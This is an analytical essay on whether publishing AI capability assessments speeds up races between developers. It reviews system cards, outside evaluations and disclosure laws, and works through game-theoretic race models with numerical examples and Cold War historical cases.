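# Whether publishing AI capability assessments intensifies the race between developers

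## What is published about AI capabilities, and what intensifying a race would mean

A capability assessment tests what an AI system can do. Some assessments are general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, with a rule for scoring the answers. Others, called dangerous capability evaluations, test for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI developers run both kinds on their own models, outside organisations and government institutes run more, and all of them publish many of the results. Researchers disagree about how publishing them affects competition between developers. A company that learns how well a rival's model performs may work faster, or spend less on safety, to keep up. It may also decide that the rival is too far ahead to be worth chasing,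 or that the rival has slowed down and it can slow down too.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference rather than a simple measurement, because anyone who reads it as evidence of ability already has some theory of what it means to be able to do the task. Each score also depends on several decisions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to explain which threat the test bears on, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, how well the model did, what human or other baseline they compared it with, and what they concluded.

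### Who publishes what

Developers usually publish their own assessment of a model in a system card, a document that accompanies the model's release and describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is typical. Anthropic compares the model with its predecessors and with thresholds the company set in advance. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and finds that the model equals or beats earlier Claude models on every cyber evaluation in the card. Much of any card is routine. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of his reviews of system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that many items have to be included in case something goes wrong and look just as a reader would expect.

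Developers sometimes give outside evaluators access that the public lacks. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let it interview staff and gave it benchmark scores for internal models, which the company uses but has not released. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the headline finding that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a composite index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

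A leaderboard ranks models from many developers by their scores on one assessment. The firm Artificial Analysis compiles a well-known one, the Intelligence Index, from nine evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's new model took first place with 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later passed it with 65, on a scorecard that both companies cite. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that such single-number rankings are easy to act on, but that knowing when and why a model fails often matters more.

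Government institutes also publish capability assessments. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, published an analysis of trends among the most capable models of the day. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the institute as treating any one benchmark result as only a snapshot and focusing on the trajectory across models. A developer reading such an analysis learns more about the pace of the whole field than about one competitor's standing.

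California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The National Law Review lists transparency reports among the obligations already in effect. A system card can meet this requirement if it contains the necessary information, so the legal report and the voluntary one may be the same document. Such a document can reveal a lot about how capable a model is, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows. OpenAI announced there on 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, that the model was its first to reach "Critical" on the company's own scale of cybersecurity capability. At that level, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to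 exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### The result, the test and the method

When a developer or evaluator reports an assessment, three things can become public. The first is the result, which is a score or a verdict such as "Critical". The second is the test itself, meaning the tasks and the grading rule. The third is the method that raised the score, which includes the training that produced the model and elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and surrounding software testers use to draw out its best performance.

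In its study of Anthropic, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that could accelerate other developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also called the details commercially sensitive and said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

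A rival that copies a published method speeds up because it learns how the method works. That is a good reason to redact methods, whatever one thinks about publishing scores. The dispute over publication and racing is about whether rivals act differently when they learn only the result. For instance, would OpenAI or Google change what it does if it learned that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but not how?

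In practice, a published capability score is nearly meaningless unless the developer also reveals a little of how the testers got it. According to *Frontier Lag*, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation (the methods used to draw out the model's performance) is really a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites 2024 work by METR on certain agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps with tools. Changing the elicitation on those tasks affected performance far more than changing the model version.

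An information hazard is a harm that comes from true information being known. In AI testing, the usual worry is about malicious users. McCaslin and colleagues warn that certain details of a chemical or biological evaluation could help someone misuse a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies the term to a race in which developers behave worse merely because they know how capable they and their competitors are, even though nobody has learned how to do anything new.

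### What would count as intensification

A race, as used here, is competition in which being first, or ahead, is worth enough that rivals give up safety for speed. If publication intensifies a race, it changes how developers behave, and one could look for that effect in a handful of places.

Faster development is the most obvious sign of an intensifying race, and outsiders can sometimes measure it, as METR did with its figure of 1.9. But a measured speed-up proves little about rivalry, because a company with better tools speeds up whether or not it has read anyone's scores. According to The Indian Express, METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

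A reduction in safety work is harder to see from outside. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviews what companies do and publish about safety. It judged that their safety frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. A drop in grades from one edition to the next would be evidence of reduced safety work, but the grades are based largely on documents and can miss a team that has lost half its testing time. McCaslin and colleagues note that in-house teams and outside evaluators already often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely.

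Earlier release would show up as a shorter interval between deployment and either the end of training or the last test result. Developers seldom have to disclose either interval. The reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose would have developers state how long they allowed for interpreting results before release. More money and more entrants are the easiest signs to count, but they are probably also the hardest to attribute to a published score, since investors and new companies respond to revenue, chip supply and many other things.

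These signs do not all mean the same thing for safety, because a developer could move faster while safety research kept up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) measures how far the most capable system is above a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness. In its model, racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means holding capability development to the speed at which safety advances. By that standard, faster development is a bad sign when it widens the gap between capability and the safety threshold.

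### A race in numbers

The safety-performance trade-off is the choice between spending effort on getting ahead and spending it on making a system safe. An example with invented figures shows why this trade-off can lead developers to be less careful than they would all prefer.

Two equally capable companies, A and B, are close to finishing a powerful system. Each can test fully, in which case its system is safe, or cut testing. A company that cuts testing finishes before a rival that tests fully, but if it wins, its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The table gives the average payoff to A, then to B.

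| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| **A cuts testing** | 80, 16 | 48, 48 |

If B tests fully, A gets 60 by testing fully too and 80 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 16 by testing fully and 48 by cutting. So A cuts whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way about A. They end up with 48 each and a one-in-five chance of disaster, though both could have had 60 and no disaster by testing fully. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can do better by changing its own choice alone, but not that the outcome is good for any of them.

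There can also be more than one equilibrium. If the chance of disaster after cut testing rises to 50%, a company that cuts alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it gets when both test fully, so full testing by both becomes an equilibrium. Cutting by both is also an equilibrium, because against a rival that cuts, full testing brings 10 and cutting brings 30. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

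Suppose the risk is 20% again, but the standings vary. Sometimes A and B are level. Otherwise one of them, equally likely to be either, is so far ahead that it wins whatever anyone does. A company that knows it is that far ahead tests fully, since 100 is better than 80. Suppose first that the companies are level one time in five and neither knows where it stands. Full testing then does better on average (60 against 56 if the rival tests fully, 49.6 against 48 if it cuts), so both test fully and no disaster happens. If the standings are published, the companies cut testing whenever they are level, which raises the overall risk to 4%. Now suppose they are level half the time. Companies that don't know the standings always cut testing, at a risk of 20%. Publication lowers the risk to 10%, because a company that learns it is far ahead goes back to full testing. In this example, whether publication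 raises or lowers the risk depends on how often the companies are level.

### Published, compared with what?

Developers would run most of the tests even if nobody published anything, because they use the results themselves. Anthropic, for instance, decides which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it could help with biological weapons. The effect of publication is therefore the difference between what rivals do when a result is public and what they would do if it stayed inside the company or went only to a government. Comparing publication with no testing at all would attribute all the effects of testing to publication. In the race models, this corresponds to comparing public information, where every developer knows every developer's capability, with private information, where each knows only its own.

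Current laws provide alternatives to publishing assessments. SB 53 lets developers report risks from the internal use of their models to a state office in confidence. Under the EU AI Act, comparable disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Even when an assessment stays private, rivals are rarely completely ignorant of a model's capabilities, since they can test the model themselves once it is released.

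The literature offers four positions on publishing AI capability assessments. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more developers know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the effect depends on how close the rivals turn out to be, because distant rivals compete less and close ones drastically reduce safety to win. A third position is that rivals who can observe each other can hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh develop this view in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and, with reservations, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies it to states. Others hold that the benefits of publication to governments and the public outweigh any effect on rivals. They can cite McCaslin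 and colleagues, who argue that outsiders need published evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

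## The view that knowing rivals' capabilities makes racing more dangerous

The claim that developers behave more dangerously when they know one another's capabilities comes from a short mathematical model. Armstrong and colleagues published it in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and again in 2016 in *AI & Society*. Economists still build on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites it for showing how the value of winning the race can weaken the incentive to be safe.

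Bostrom, one of the paper's three authors, later applied the model to openness. In a note to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he wrote that in this simple model, more transparency about capabilities would be expected to make the race worse, even if it revealed nothing that helped anyone design an AI system. That would be a strong reason not to publish scores, but the model's formulas support a narrower claim, as some algebra shows.

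### How the model works

In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI system, and each has a capability c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes this as how quickly the developer could build the system with its talent, money and other resources if it took no safety precautions. Each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.

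Each developer then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's system runs, so the losers' precautions don't affect whether it causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a developer gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

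The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A developer that gives up all its safety adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that seldom makes up for a difference in capability. If μ is 0.5, the least capable developer can beat the most capable one by abandoning safety if its rival keeps full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, so people can do little to change it.

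Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium three times, with different assumptions about what the developers know.

### What developers do when they know nothing

Suppose no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all face the same problem, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning safely is worth s to it on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut therefore gains it εes/μ. But the developer might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and it would now win with a riskier system. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when s = μ/(en), which gives

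risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ is at least en.

One case in the model assumes that a developer doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who generalised the model, treat this case as a lower bound on what competitors know, because real competitors probably have at least some understanding of how to build the technology.

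### What developers do when they know only their own capability

Under private information, each developer knows only its own capability. A highly capable developer is probably ahead, so it has more to lose by winning with an unsafe system. A less capable one can win only if all its rivals are even weaker, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

The same comparison of gains and costs applies, with one difference. Safety now rises with capability, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut lets a developer overtake more of its possible rivals. The gain and the cost are equal when e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, where K is short for 1 + e(n − 1). A developer whose capability is K or more takes full precautions. The most capable developer always wins, and averaging over all the capabilities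 it might have gives

risk of disaster = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

### What developers do when they know everyone's capability

Under public information, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore worth it only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently, s > Δ/e.

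So the leader can be as safe as Δ/e, but no safer. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.4, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. Once the gap is as large as e, the leader can take full precautions and still win. Averaging over all possible gaps gives

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

### Some worked examples

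In a race between two developers, let e = 1 and μ = 2. When the developers know nothing, en is 2, which equals μ, so both take full precautions and the risk is 0. When each knows its own capability, K is 2 and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 1/3. When both capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. In this example, the risk rises each time the developers learn more, as the paper's abstract would suggest.

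Now let e and μ both be 0.5. With no information, the risk is 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.50. With private information, K is 1.5 and the risk is 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78. With public information, the risk is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67, so in this race publication makes a disaster less likely than it is with private information.

The table adds three more cases calculated from the same formulas.

| Developers (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
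|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

With two developers and e = 0.5, publication lowers the risk when μ is below 5/3 and raises it when μ is higher. Under the formulas, publication lowers the risk for any number of developers if μ is less than e and e is less than 1. With e = 1, publication never lowers the risk, and it leaves the risk unchanged when μ is 1 or less.

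The number of developers can matter much more than what they know about each other. At e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two developers to five raises the risk under public information from 0.42 to 0.67. With five developers, publication raises the risk by only about half a percentage point. But at μ = 8, publication turns a fairly safe race among five developers into a dangerous one.

### Weak winners and close runners-up

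Publication affects the danger because it changes when developers take risks. Under private information, a developer takes risks when its own capability is low. A weak developer can win only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. Under public information, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, however capable they both are. Armstrong and colleagues show that for large μ, the risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ under private information but only in proportion to 1/μ under public information.

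In the last row of the table, a developer that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is 5 or more. All five developers fall below 5 in only about 10% of races. But the top two are within 1 of each other in about 49% of races, and in those races the leader cuts its precautions if both know how close they are.

When μ is small, every developer is too weak to take full precautions. With two developers and e and μ both at 0.5, full precautions would require a capability of 1.5, but neither developer's capability can exceed 0.5. The winner's capability averages 1/3, so its safety level averages only 0.22. Scores also differ by only a third as much as capabilities do, so a developer that doesn't know its rival's capability has a lot to gain from a small cut in safety.

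If the two developers can see each other's capabilities, the gap between them averages 1/6 and the leader's safety level averages 1/3, which is still dangerous but better than 0.22. With enmity at 0.5, the runner-up gets half the value of a safe win when the leader succeeds, so it stops trying to catch up fairly soon, and the leader can be more careful.

### What follows for publication

"Racing to the Precipice" claims in its abstract that danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. This is right if one compares no information with full information. But developers test their own models anyway, so publication only takes them from private to public information. Armstrong and colleagues say the effect of this step depends on the enmity between teams and on μ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety (see their section on "the curse of too much information").

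In every case where there is any difference in risk, the risk rises when developers learn their own capability. In the first row of the table, this step accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points of risk, and publication adds about 8 more. In the second row, it adds 28 points, and publication then removes 11.

The harm from learning one's own capability isn't a good argument against testing, though. In the model, a developer uses knowledge of its own capability only to decide how much risk to take in order to win. Real tests also help a developer decide which safeguards its system needs. The model leaves out this benefit, so we can't use it to judge whether testing is good or bad overall.

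Armstrong and colleagues doubt that outsiders have much control over what developers know, but they suggest encouraging developers to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep what they know secret when either is high. They don't estimate either quantity for any real competition, so the model doesn't show which advice applies to today's developers.

Bostrom's note therefore claims more than the formulas support if it is about publishing scores that developers already know privately. He is more cautious in the main text of his article, where he calls the effect of openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps society oversee AI and adapt to it but could worsen the race "in some models". He also points out that better planning requires openness about what AI projects can do and intend to do, but not about technical details.

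He has a different worry about sharing algorithms and source code. If everyone has the same methods, he argues, developers will end up closer together, and a leader will find it harder to pause. For example, if a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works, a team that stops to build it in a close race might lose the lead to someone less careful. In the model's terms, sharing methods makes the gap Δ smaller, whereas publishing a score only reveals how large the gap already is.

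### Would developers agree to keep quiet?

Before the developers know who is ahead, their interests coincide with everyone else's on whether to publish capabilities. Bova and colleagues' formula for a developer's expected payoff works out to the expected level of safety multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. All the developers would therefore prefer whichever makes the race safer, secrecy or publication.

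Sticking to secrecy may be harder once the results are known. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a game between an attacker and a defender, in which an AI system on the defender's side learns whether the defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, the AI system has an incentive to prove it publicly, because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker can therefore treat silence as a sign of weakness, which leaves the defender worse off on average than if nobody had been able to disclose anything. The problem would disappear if the AI system could commit in advance to revealing nothing useful.

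AI developers could have a similar problem. A developer with an excellent score may want to announce it to impress customers and investors, whom the Armstrong model leaves out. Rivals would then draw conclusions about the developers that stayed silent. An agreement to keep scores secret would need a way to stop the developer with the best score from breaking it.

Bova and colleagues also find an advantage of public information that the original paper doesn't consider. They add a windfall clause to the model, under which developers promise to give away a share of any enormous profits. This lowers the effective enmity, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what it gives away. Suppose two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2 each pledge half, and both regard the donations as worth 80% as much as a win of their own. The effective enmity falls to about 0.56, and the risk under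 public information falls from 0.42 to 0.25. Bova and colleagues find that developers are often willing to join a wider range of such clauses once they know everyone's capabilities. If published scores make these agreements easier to reach, that could outweigh the danger that publication adds in some races.

### What if developers assume the worst about a hidden rival?

The argument for secrecy rests on the doubtful assumption that developers who can't see their rivals will stay fairly calm. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that, in a model of technological races, safety is greatest when the leader is far enough ahead to feel secure and spend resources on precautions. But a leader that knows nothing about its rivals' progress can't know that it is far ahead. If it is cautious, it may assume that they are at least level with it and spend as little on safety as it can.

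The model's assumptions rule this out. Under private information, each developer knows the exact distribution of its rivals' capabilities, which a real company does not, and reasons correctly from it. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 2, a developer with a capability of 1.8 calculates that it has a 90% chance of being ahead and sets its safety level at 0.9.

Suppose instead that each developer assumes its rival is exactly level and acts as if it knew this. The assumed gap is then zero, so each sets its safety level at Δ/e = 0, and a disaster is certain. In the same example, developers that reason correctly under secrecy face a risk of 1/3, and publication raises it to 5/12. But if both developers assumed they were level in more than one race in eight, and reasoned correctly in the others, the risk under secrecy would exceed 5/12 and publication would be safer.

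The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is the best-known case of developers assuming the worst. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some worry remained until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed over delay partly to American uncertainty about how far Germany had got. Germany had decided in 1942 against a comparable effort, and *Are you really in a race?* describes the American sprint as based on a mistake. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

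This shows that secrecy can drive a race, but not that it usually does, since it is a single case from a world war, when hostility was extreme. Einstein was also speaking with hindsight, and what scientists did at the time suggests that good news about a rival has less effect than he imagined. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but very few of his colleagues did, because by then the work no longer depended on the German threat.

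Assuming the worst may also be less damaging than the calculation above suggests. In the model, a developer that assumes its rival is far ahead, rather than level, has no reason to cut its precautions, because it would lose anyway. And publication reassures a leader only if the gap turns out to be large. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the gap is large enough for full precautions in a quarter of races. If the two developers are level, the worst-case assumption is correct and publishing their scores only confirms it.

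I think the objection succeeds against any general claim that ignorance is safer.

 The claim holds only where developers who can't see their rivals make sensible guesses about them.

### Other assumptions that affect the result

Unlike the 2013 abstract, the abstract of the 2016 journal version adds at the end that the findings point towards safer development of AI if they persist in more realistic models. Several of the model's simplifications are directly relevant to publishing capability assessments.

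Each developer in the model chooses its safety level once, so Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static game. Armstrong and colleagues describe how developers could reach the equilibrium in practice, with each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by cutting further. But no developer in the model can see a rival slow down and do the same, so the model leaves out one of the main benefits visibility might have.

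The developer with the highest score also wins for certain, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. This makes a close runner-up so dangerous, because a tiny advantage in score decides who gets the whole prize. If luck played a larger part, a small cut in safety would only slightly improve a developer's chance of winning, and a leader that saw a rival close behind would have less reason to take risks.

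All the developers also have the same enmity towards one another. Under public information, only the runner-up's enmity matters, because the leader's safety level depends on when the runner-up would stop chasing. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can set its safety level at 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only at 0.4 if it is 1. The leader can learn from a published score how close the runner-up is, but not how much the runner-up would mind losing.

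Finally, enmity in the model stays the same whatever the developers reveal. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach, and they list trust among the things that reduce enmity. Publication could therefore reduce the risk even in races where it looks harmful. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 1/3 under secrecy and 5/12 under publication. If publication also built enough trust to bring enmity below about 0.76, the risk would be lower than under secrecy.

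## The view that the effect depends on how close the rivals are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also affects who wins. They conclude that publishing capabilities then makes the race safer, unless a small lead almost guarantees a win.

### Adding luck to the race

Most of the set-up stays the same, except that the competitors are two states. What changes is how performance, meaning capability minus safety, decides the winner. If one state's performance is higher than the other's by d, its chance of winning is

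1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, because even a well-equipped team may be unlucky. They expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows roughly what to do.

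The effect of luck is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and know it. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut gains it mεes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its system is now riskier in those cases, so it also loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/(em). With e = 0.9, both states take full precautions if m is 2.2 or less. Their safety level falls to 0.56 at m = 4, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20.

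### Far apart or neck and neck

Publication can calm states that turn out to be far apart, or alarm states that turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. As in the 2013 model, the danger comes mainly from close races under public information and from weak states under private information. When m is high, a tiny cut in safety greatly improves a state's chances in a close race. As m falls, the temptation to make that cut fades quickly, while weak states that can't see their rivals become more careful only slowly. The risk under public information therefore drops faster and eventually falls below the risk under private information.

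The paper plots an example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, where public information is riskier above m = 6 and safer below it. An AI-focused version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, therefore concludes that the 2013 finding holds only when decisiveness is high.

### When the better performer always wins

The 2013 formulas show when publication is harmful without luck. For two developers, if μ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) under private information and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) under public information. The second is larger when

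μ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (e + 1)³ instead of (e + 1)², which appears to be a misprint. With the square, the threshold at e = 1 is 5/3, which agrees with the earlier result that publication is harmful when μ = 2. The cube would raise the threshold to 3 and wrongly imply that publication helps in that case.

Neither version covers the plotted example, where μ is less than 1 + e. With no luck involved, the private risk there is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), or 49.47%, and the public risk is 49.48%. Publication therefore makes almost no difference in this case, although the example is used to illustrate its danger. Any sizeable hazard from publication in the figure must come from intermediate values of m.

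### How large is the hazard?

Solving the paper's equations numerically for the same example gives the following approximate risks of disaster.

| Decisiveness (m) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 6 | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 52% |
| 20 | 49% | 55% |
| 100 | 49% | 52% |
| No limit | 49% | 49% |

Publication switches from reducing risk to increasing it between m = 5 and m = 6, in line with the figure. At the values in the table, it removes about 5 percentage points of risk at m = 4 and adds at most about 6, at m = 20. Decisiveness has a much larger effect, with risk under public information rising by 24 points between m = 4 and m = 20.

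However, the private column is probably too high, because the formula behind it fails a simple test. When μ is 0, both states have the same capability and there is nothing to learn about either, so private and public information should lead to the same choices. With e = 1, the public equations and the paper's formula for states that know nothing both give a safety level of 2/m, but the private formula gives only about 1.39/m. The private formula seems to apply luck to each state's capability, whereas the rule for winning applies it to performance, which also depends on the safety the state has chosen.

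Calculating the states' best choices directly from the rule for winning gives a private risk of roughly 24% at m = 4 and 34% at m = 6, compared with public risks of 31% and 44%. On this calculation, publication raises the risk on both sides of the supposed switch, and by more than the figure shows.

Publication can still make a race safer in the model, as in the earlier example with e and μ both at 0.5 and no luck. Whether it does depends on how widely capabilities vary and how much the rivals mind losing. The claim that low decisiveness favours publication needs a corrected calculation before anyone relies on it. The finding that luck makes close races safer is more reliable, because the example of two equal states doesn't use the doubtful formula.

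Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's system can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows, whatever the states know about each other. Each state benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which usually takes more risks. AI companies that fall behind still release their models, so this version probably fits them better than the basic one.

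### Four cases from the Cold War

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap between rivals and public or private information. They chose the cases to fit the theory, so the fit is weak evidence for it. The details of the cases are more useful, because some of them don't match what the theory predicts.

The first case, the race to build intercontinental missiles, is an example of a large gap between rivals under private information. In October 1957, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

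This supports the view that secrecy can make a state overestimate its rival and race harder. Whether the truth would have slowed the build-up is less clear. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up happened after it had discovered that it was ten times better armed. In the model, a leader that learns it has a large lead should become more careful. The case is also a poor fit for a model about inventing a risky technology, since by then both countries had working missiles and were adding more. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such build-ups from the kind of race they model.

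The second case, Sputnik, fits better. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, he made the delayed Vanguard project a priority again. An American satellite test failed in December, but the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

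Here a public demonstration of capability clearly made a close rival hurry, but the evidence for the loss of safety that the theory predicts is thinner. The authors accept in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example of its dangers. Sputnik was also at least part of the prize, since it made the Soviet Union the first country to put a satellite into orbit. A test score for an unfinished AI system may provoke a weaker reaction.

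South Africa's nuclear programme is the example of a small gap under private information. The country worked on a bomb in secret from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. Secrecy may well have helped, but it is hard to identify a close competitor that would otherwise have raced. The United States and the Soviet Union had possessed nuclear weapons for decades and weren't racing South Africa to get them. The main dangers South Africa avoided were isolation and retaliation, and the United States was still suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it.

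The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries let others see their nuclear capabilities and don't try to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this restraint to the reassuring effect of a large and visible gap. They point out that even countries with the technical means, such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to race, and they attribute North Korea's decision to race to its greater hostility towards its rivals. But members of the treaty also receive civilian nuclear technology, and a country that started a weapons programme would risk strong international retaliation. Visibility makes this bargain enforceable, but the case doesn't show that a country would give up merely because it could see how far behind it was.

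Of the four cases, Sputnik most clearly supports the theory's claim that news of a close rival speeds up development. The missile race gives little support to its other claim, that news of a large gap slows development. In the remaining case, the effect of such news can't be separated from the effects of the treaty's rewards and penalties.

### When a laggard gambles

A large gap doesn't always make a race safer, even in theory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which two players learn about a technology over time. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a player has a fixed chance of moving up to the next. A player can wait or deploy the technology at any level up to its own. Deploying at its own level is dangerous, and deploying one level below is less so. A player at the third level has mastered the technology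 and can't cause a disaster.

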